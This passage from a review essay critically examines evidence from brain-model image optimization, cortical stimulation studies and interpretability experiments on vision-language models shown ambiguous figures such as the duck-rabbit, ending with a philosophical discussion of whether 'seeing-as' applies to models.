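They tested only one photograph and one drawing, so the table gives only a rough idea of the gap. The score also does not track how facelike a picture is. Bladon and Bent ran the optimizer five times for each region, and the run with the highest predicted activity in the face area did not clearly produce the best face. In their display of all 35 pictures, they replaced one of the five for the face area with the clearest face their method had ever produced. The caption discloses this and recommends choosing representative pictures by eye. But the display is meant to let readers judge whether the model has learned that this region responds to faces, and choosing the most facelike picture makes the evidence look stronger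 than it is.

Some images were also predicted to activate another area more than their target. The image optimized for area V3 produced more predicted activity in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179). Bladon and Bent describe this as the only such case, but their own figures contain another, since the image for V2 produced slightly more in V1 (0.158) than in V2 (0.138). Neighboring visual areas do respond to similar things, and the objective penalized only the average activity across the rest of the cortex. Still, it would be misleading to present the V3 image as showing what V3 in particular responds to.

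All of these numbers are predictions from a model of the brain, and nobody was scanned while looking at the optimized images. TRIBE v2 learned from scans of people watching natural videos, but the optimizer searches for images unlike anything in those videos, where the model's predictions are least trustworthy. The experiment can show that the model has learned some known facts about the cortex, but not that a human face area would respond four times as strongly to the optimized image as to a face.

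Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, showed such images to people. They built models from the scans of eight people and used the models to pick, from 72,000 photographs, the 40 with the highest predicted activity in part of the fusiform face area. They also used a generator to make 40 synthetic images for the same purpose. Six new people viewed both sets in a scanner, along with images predicted to have an average effect.

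Both sets raised activity in the face area above the level for the average images, as the models had predicted. But the synthetic images did not raise it significantly more than the photographs did. The synthetic images did better in a face region farther forward in the brain, and a second experiment repeated this result. Gu and colleagues also made separate sets of images for a region that responds to written words, and there the photographs did better. These results suggest that a large advantage in a model may shrink or disappear in a brain, but they don't directly test Bladon and Bent's pictures. Gu and colleagues' generator makes fairly realistic images, and their photographs were the best of thousands.

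### Changing what people see

A strong response to an image shows what can excite a part of the brain, but not what effects that activity has. Electrical stimulation tests those effects more directly, much as steering does in a network. Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes placed on the brain before surgery, and doctors can pass a small current through the electrodes while the patient is awake.

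In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) recorded from eight such patients to find which sites responded more to faces than to other pictures. They then stimulated 52 sites around the fusiform gyrus, the fold of the brain that contains the face area, while the patients looked at a person's face and reported whether it changed.

| Site's normal response | Sites stimulated | Sites where the face looked distorted |
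|---|---|---|
| Stronger for faces | 24 | 6 |
| Not selective for faces | 28 | 3 |

Patients never reported a distortion when the researchers only pretended to apply current. One patient said that an eye "became someone else's" and that the face had turned into a cartoon. He also saw changes in his own face in a mirror and in a face drawn on paper. When he was stimulated with his eyes closed, he reported seeing a face.

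A site's normal response only loosely predicted the effect of stimulating it. Stimulation had an effect at 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and 3of the 28 others, a difference small enough to be chance. Location predicted the effect better, since all nine effective sites were among the 31 toward the back of the fusiform gyrus. The three effective sites that were not face-selective lay right beside sites that were, and Schrouff and colleagues think the current spread to those neighbors. They call the patients' reports anecdotal because time and equipment in the hospital did not allow a controlled experiment. The main test also used only faces, so it could not show whether other objects, such as a cup, would have looked distorted too.

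Altered images can also change what people report, without any contact with the brain. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks, the kind that produce clearer feature visualizations, to design small changes to photographs. These changes often led people to report a different kind of object, and could steer their reports toward a category the researchers chose. Changes of similar size designed with ordinary networks had little effect. The result suggests that robust networks rely on some of the same patterns as human vision, but it does not show which part of the brain those patterns act on.

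A percept that researchers have forced in this way might show what the stimulated area normally does, part of what it does, or only that this disturbance is enough to produce this experience.

Pressing gently on a closed eye makes people see patches of light, although the eye's job isn't to detect pressure from fingers. The experience of light is a better guide to what the cells are for than the pressure that triggered it, because the rest of the brain treats activity from the retina as a sign of light, even when a finger caused it.

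Evolved images are triggers, like the finger. They show what can make a cell fire, and Bardon and colleagues' results show how little a trigger may resemble what the cell usually responds to. The face that a patient sees with his eyes closed is an effect of brain activity rather than a trigger for it. It suggests that later parts of his brain use activity at the stimulated site as evidence of a face. On an account like Millikan's, based on how a signal is used, that is a reason to say that the activity represents a face and, with his eyes closed, misrepresents the world.

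The comparison with the eye has limits, though. The optic nerve is the retina's only route to the rest of the brain, so it is clear where the signal comes from. A current in the fusiform gyrus excites many cells in a pattern that no photograph would produce, and may spread along connections to other areas. The effect might therefore depend on a pathway that the brain does not use to see ordinary faces, as in the network where changing an idle neuron altered the dog score. A distorted face is even weaker evidence, because damage to almost any step in seeing a face could distort it.

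For the posterior fusiform gyrus as a whole, the second interpretation is the most reasonable. Sites there that respond to faces and also change how faces look when stimulated probably contribute to seeing faces, but we can't tell from stimulation what they contribute. They might signal that a face is present, or supply the shape of an eye to another area that signals this. At the 18 face-selective sites where stimulation changed nothing, the normal response to faces is strong but has no known effect on perception. The evidence about single face cells is weaker, because each electrode in these patients was about two millimeters across and covered a great many neurons.

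## Showing ambiguous figures to vision-language models

Schrouff and colleagues' patients could describe how a face changed, whereas InceptionV1 can only score labels. A vision-language model gives written answers to written questions about pictures, and researchers can still read and change its internal activity. Its image encoder turns a picture into lists of activations, and its language model uses those lists and the question to write an answer.

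If such a model calls the duck-rabbit a duck, the encoder may have passed on evidence only for a duck, or it may have passed on evidence for both animals and the language model named only one.

### What the models answer

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) ran the first broad benchmark in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*. They collected 29 ambiguous figures, including duck-rabbits, Necker cubes and versions of Rubin's vase, a drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces in profile. They tested twelve models on these figures and on copies that were rotated or had altered brightness or color, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to descriptions of each figure's two interpretations.

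Most models clearly preferred one reading, usually the duck and the two faces. Changing the brightness or color made little difference to most of them, but rotation and wording mattered more. One figure looks like either a grimacing face or a beggar, and when the researchers replaced "beggar" with the rarer word "panhandler", the models shifted strongly toward the face. Some models trained on the same captioned images but with different language models preferred nearly opposite readings of some figures, so the preference came partly from the language model.

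The models' preferences matched people's first impressions only loosely. That comparison relied on three students, but the researchers also used an earlier experiment in which 70 people viewed eight versions of Rubin's vase. People favored the vase in two versions where the faces merge into a continuous background, but the models did not.

Famous figures are less reliable as tests because the training data probably include discussions of them. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed models pictures that only resemble famous illusions, such as a plain duck and two lines of obviously different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these pictures as the illusions they resembled, and nearly all when the question began "In the following visual illusion".

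Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured the same problem with illusions of size, color and direction. GPT-5 answered 91.7 percent of the classic versions correctly, but only 4.5 percent of versions altered so that the famous answer was wrong. When they removed the pattern that causes the illusion, its accuracy was 96.6 percent on the unaltered pictures and 52.2 percent on the altered ones. So GPT-5 had some trouble with altered pictures in general, but much more when they looked like a famous illusion. Sun and colleagues found that other models failed for different reasons, and some seemed to have trouble processing the pictures at all. A model that answers "duck" for the duck-rabbit may likewise be repeating what people usually write about it.

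### Looking for both animals in the encoder

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined the internals of one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. Agate collected 40 captions for each of 83 ambiguous figures, or 3,320 in total. Most of the figures came from AmbiBench, a larger collection whose dataset card, *AmbiBench Metadata*, gives "duck; rabbit" as an example of a reference answer. That answer lists the readings the drawing supports rather than what a viewer sees at one moment.

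For 38 figures, the captions strongly favored one reading. For ten others, at least 95 percent of the captions mentioned neither reading. They described a Necker cube, for example, as a wireframe drawing of a cube. When Agate asked instead "Is this an X or a Y?", the model chose a reading for all ten. Agate infers that the model already had the information and had not reported it. But a model without that information would also have to pick one of the two words. Asking the same question about an unrelated picture would show how much of the choice comes from the question.

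Agate then trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder layer that supplies the language model. For each type of figure, Agate gathered unambiguous pictures of each reading, such as plain ducks and plain rabbits, and selected the 15 features that best picked out each. Let D(x) be the average activation of the duck features for a picture x, and R(x) the average for the rabbit features. A figure counts as holding both readings if

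D(x) > median of D over the rabbit pictures

and

R(x) > median of R over the duck pictures

By this test, both sets of features were active for 50 of the 69 figures that Agate could analyze, or 72 percent.

| Type of figure | Counted as holding both readings |
|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young/old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| Face/vase | 7 of 16 |
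| Schröder's stairs | 1 of 4 |

The threshold is low. A plain duck will nearly always pass the first condition, because the duck features respond more to ducks than to rabbits. If the median in the second condition is the middle value across the duck pictures, about half of those pictures lie above it by definition. About half of the plain ducks would therefore count as holding both a duck and a rabbit. (The share would be smaller if many of them had a rabbit activation of exactly zero, but then any trace of activity would be enough to pass.)

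The 72 percent should therefore be compared with roughly 50 percent, not zero. Half of 69 is about 35, so the excess is about 15 figures. Chance would produce an excess that large less than once in a thousand times if the figures were independent, but many are versions of the same few drawings. Far more than half of the duck-rabbits and Necker cubes exceeded the threshold, while the face/vase figures exceeded it no more often than plain pictures might. The result would be easier to interpret with a stricter threshold that only 5 percent of plain ducks would exceed.

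Agate notes that the study covers one vision-language model and one sparse autoencoder, and has no baseline with randomly chosen features. That baseline matters because many of the ambiguous figures are line drawings, while most of the plain pictures of animals and people came from image generators. If line drawings raise the activation of many features, the rabbit features could respond to a drawing that looks nothing like a rabbit.

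Even an improved test would not establish what the features represent. A feature that separates rabbits from ducks may respond to two long shapes side by side. The duck-rabbit contains such shapes, so the feature's activity would show that the encoder had detected them, but not that it had classified them as ears.

### Pushing the model toward the other reading

To test whether these features affect the captions, Agate steered the encoder by adding the average direction of the 15 features for one reading. It did this at six strengths and generated one caption per figure at each strength.

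Without steering, 11 of the 12 captions for the duck-rabbits named a duck. Steering toward the rabbit produced rabbit captions for 2 of the 12 figures at the three lowest strengths, 3 at the next, and 4 at the two highest. The increase is in the expected direction, but the weakest and strongest steering differ by only two captions, which could easily be chance. Repeating each caption 40 times, as in the first part of the study, would have given a much better estimate.

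Steering never produced a caption describing any of the seven young/old-woman figures as young or old, at any strength or in either direction. It did change other details. At the highest strength, one caption mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and a feather-like hair accessory. Agate concludes that the encoder carries both readings of these figures, and that something in the language model prevents it from choosing between them.

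The failure has simpler explanations. The prompt only asked for a description, and the unsteered captions never mentioned age either. The language model might have registered the change in apparent age and still written about the hair. Asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" while steering would test this, but Agate did not combine the two methods. (The paper is also inconsistent about what happens without steering, describing the answers to the direct question as evenly balanced in some places and lopsided in others.)

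Steering often fails. LLaVA's encoder belongs to the CLIP family, and in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph and colleagues could steer only about a tenth of the CLIP features they tested, though they used an earlier layer than Agate did. When steering fails to change a caption, the most likely reason may be that the chosen direction is a poor one for steering, not that the reading is absent or that the language model has blocked it.

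### Ambiguous figures that no model has seen

Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, avoided the problem of famous figures by making new ones. They used an image generator to produce drawings that look like a duck's head at one angle and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. Another model classified 100 candidates at both angles, and they kept the 50 that it consistently classified as the intended animal at each angle. They tested five LLaVA models on these drawings and on the *Harper's Weekly* duck-rabbit, usually asking the models to list every animal in the picture.

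Rotation produced a clear switch from one animal to the other for 40 to 44 of the 50 drawings, depending on the model. On the *Harper's* figure, a red circle around the duck's bill made the models more likely to name the duck, and one near the rabbit's mouth made them more likely to name the rabbit. Those regions roughly match where people look when they report each animal.

Adding the verbal cue "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" also made a rabbit answer more likely. The Easter cue recalls the Bruggers' study of visitors to Zurich Zoo. On its own, the cues' effect would be weak evidence about how the models handle the picture, because a language model might name a rabbit after reading about Easter whatever it was shown.

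As a control, Takatsuki and colleagues gave the same cues with pictures in a matching style that showed only the animal that was not cued. With first-letter cues, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the cued animal a probability of 23 to 43 percent for the ambiguous drawings, but only 3 to 5 percent for the control pictures. When the picture showed a rabbit and the cue was that the answer began with "d", the model became more likely to name a deer, a dog or a donkey, but hardly more likely to name a duck. The cues could make the model favor one reading of a picture over another only if the picture supported both.

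Cues affected some models more than others. In one of four models from outside the LLaVA family, even the strongest first-letter cue changed the probability of a rabbit answer by less than one percentage point.

### One animal or two

People see the duck-rabbit as one animal at a time, and the models nearly always name only one. The models might do this because they tend to give short answers, so Takatsuki and colleagues also showed them pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side. They calculated how much of the probability among the most likely answers went to those naming a single animal. They also asked the models separately how many objects the picture contained.

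| Picture | Probability of answering "1" object | Share of answers naming one animal |
|---|---|---|
| *Harper's* duck-rabbit | 88–99% | 93–100% |
| New ambiguous drawings | 88–99% | 88–100% |
| Raven-bear figure | 18–94% | 49–100% |
| A duck and a rabbit side by side | 0–3% | 0–2% |

(The ranges cover the five LLaVA models.)

The models listed two animals when the picture contained two, so their single answers did not just reflect a tendency to name one animal. In the raven-bear figure, the background of one animal forms the other, which makes it easier to count two objects. The three models that were least confident that the figure showed one object gave 43 to 51 percent of the probability to answers naming both animals, while the other two named only one. This is consistent with the idea that a model names one animal because it counts one object, but five related models and one figure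 are weak evidence.

Two readings of an image are sometimes compatible. *GestaltBench* (2026) includes a generated scene of a park bench under cherry trees, with white ornaments arranged to spell "Faith". When told that the scene also formed letters, GPT-4o described the bench and reported the word. The ornaments can be both decorations and letters, whereas one head cannot belong to both a duck and a rabbit. Reporting two readings is therefore not evidence that a model handles ambiguity better than people do.

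### Where the model settles

Takatsuki and colleagues then traced the two readings through the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The encoder passes the language model a list of activations for each of a picture's 576 patches. To see what a patch contributed, they applied the language model's final step, which normally chooses the next word, to that patch's activations in earlier layers. For the duck-rabbit, this step favored "bird" at some patches and "rabbit" at others. These patches roughly matched the regions the model drew information from for each answer.

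Setting the activations of one animal's patches to zero reduced the probability of naming that animal almost to nothing. This is better evidence than Agate's count of active features that the model uses information about both animals, because it shows an effect on the answer. But zeroing the patches for the duck's bill is a little like covering the bill in the drawing. It shows that the answer "bird" depends on this region, not that the activations there represent a whole bird.

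Both answers gained support from about the 20th of the language model's 32 layers and competed until the last layer. As the researchers rotated the drawing or moved the red circle, the balance between bird and rabbit patches changed roughly in step with the final answer. This supports Agate's view that the encoder does not decide between the two readings, but the evidence is not independent because both studies used LLaVA models with closely related encoders.

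The verbal cues worked differently. Most of their effect came from processing of the text itself, although the control pictures show that the result still had to fit the image. The researchers had expected a cue to change which parts of the picture influenced the language model. They tested this by replacing the signals used to search the image with those from a run with an uninformative cue. This accounted for only about 3 percent of the cue's effect.

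To test the link with counting, the researchers copied activations from the model's run on the picture of two animals into its run on an ambiguous drawing, one patch at a time. A few patches made the model more likely both to answer "2" and to continue its list with "and". Most of these were not the patches that favored "bird" or "rabbit". Counting and naming therefore seem to share some causes. But a patch from a picture of two animals may carry other information, such as the presence of a second body, so the experiment does not show that the count itself controls the answer. In another model, some patches affected the "and" but had little effect on the count.

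### Where people and classifiers draw the line

A drawing that is evenly ambiguous to a person may not be to a network. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, using eight ImageNet classifiers, which have no language model. They made 300 pictures by giving an image generator mixtures of the numerical codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit", ranging from 30 to 70 percent rabbit. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one animal.

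For each person and classifier, the researchers fitted a curve, which in its simplest form is

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(m − m₀)])

where m is the share of rabbit in the mixture, m₀ is the share at which both answers are equally likely, and b sets how sharply the answers change there. On average, people's switching point was between 47 and 49 percent rabbit, depending on the generator's settings. The classifiers' was between 36 and 46 percent, so they tended to label a picture "rabbit" when people still called it a duck. Most classifiers also switched more sharply. At one typical setting, each extra percentage point of rabbit near the switching point raised the share of rabbit answers by about 6 points for people and 7 to 9 points for the classifiers.

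The halfway point of the mixture has no special significance, since it depends on the codes the generator uses. The classifiers' preference for rabbits may also come partly from the available labels. Hu and colleagues counted three ImageNet labels as rabbits but only two as ducks, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". They averaged the labels to allow for this difference, but a generic brown or white duck may not fit either duck label well. In a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, where the labels cover elephants better, the classifiers were less biased, though most still differed from people in the same direction.

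Many of the pictures are also hybrids rather than figures that fit two animals equally well. The result is still relevant to feature visualization, because two observers who recognize ordinary ducks and rabbits equally well can give different names to a strange picture between the two. A viewer who calls an optimized image a duck may be using a different boundary between ducks and rabbits from the network's.

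### What the picture supports and what the model reports

These experiments separate what a picture supports, what information the encoder carries, what the model can be pushed to produce, and what it reports. A claim about one does not establish the others. The young/old-woman figures support two readings, but LLaVA's captions mentioned neither, even with steering. A rabbit picture with a cue for "duck" shows the opposite risk, since a researcher who tested only ambiguous drawings could have overestimated the cue's effect.

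Activity inside a model can also conflict with its answer. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) describes tests that used pictures with captions that named something else. The models often answered wrongly when asked about either the picture or the caption, but probes could recover both from their internal activity, so a wrong answer did not mean that the model had lost the information.

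Researchers could use Takatsuki and colleagues' control in experiments on feature visualization. Suppose people see a dog's head in the picture for unit 143 after reading the caption "dog detector". The researchers could put the same caption under pictures for units that have nothing to do with dogs. If people saw dogs in those pictures too, the caption would be the cause. If they saw dogs only in the picture for unit 143, the picture would at least support that interpretation, though the unit might still respond only to the fur.

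### Does "seeing-as" apply to a model?

Agate compares the neutral question, "What is in this image?", to Wittgenstein's "seeing" and the forced choice to his "seeing-as". For Agate, the comparison concerns the structure of perception and does not imply a claim that LLaVA has experiences. Takatsuki and colleagues also warn against inferring experience from similar reports.

The comparison is loose even if we set experience aside. Someone who has only ever seen the rabbit will answer "a rabbit" to either question without having noticed an aspect. Noticing an aspect also doesn't change the figure, but rotating the drawing or adding a red circle does, so a new answer is no more surprising than it would be for a different picture.

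Verbal cues leave the picture unchanged, but in LLaVA they cannot change the encoder's output, because the encoder processes the picture without access to the question. Agate treats the effect of the question as support for Hanson's view that what people believe affects what they see, and locates this effect in the language model. In this kind of model, the effect has to arise there because of the design. A better test would use a model whose image processing depends on the question, as in some of the models Panagopoulou and colleagues studied.

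Macpherson distinguishes a change of experience from a change of judgment. The cues' effect on LLaVA looks more like a change of judgment, since it arises mostly in the text processing. The model also doesn't switch spontaneously between interpretations, because it encodes a fixed picture only once. A different answer on a second try may only reflect the random choice of words. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest studying models that can zoom in on parts of a picture and gather new evidence, which would allow something closer to switching.

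Wittgenstein also imagined "aspect-blind" people, for whom a figure would never jump from one aspect to another. Such a person might know that the drawing can stand for a duck or a rabbit and name either on request. Dinishak points out that someone can see two faces clearly and still miss their likeness, so missing an aspect differs from having poor eyesight. The LLaVA models' answers are compatible with this kind of blindness, so it would be clearer to say that a model reports the duck reading than that it sees the figure as a duck.

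Whether the model represents a duck is a separate question, because none of Harding's three criteria mentions experience. By those criteria, activity in some patches represents a bird if it carries information about birds, the language model uses it to answer "bird", and it can be wrong. The duck-rabbit is a poor test of the last criterion because neither answer is a mistake. A plain rabbit that the model called a duck would be a better test, since correcting the activity in those patches should then correct the answer.
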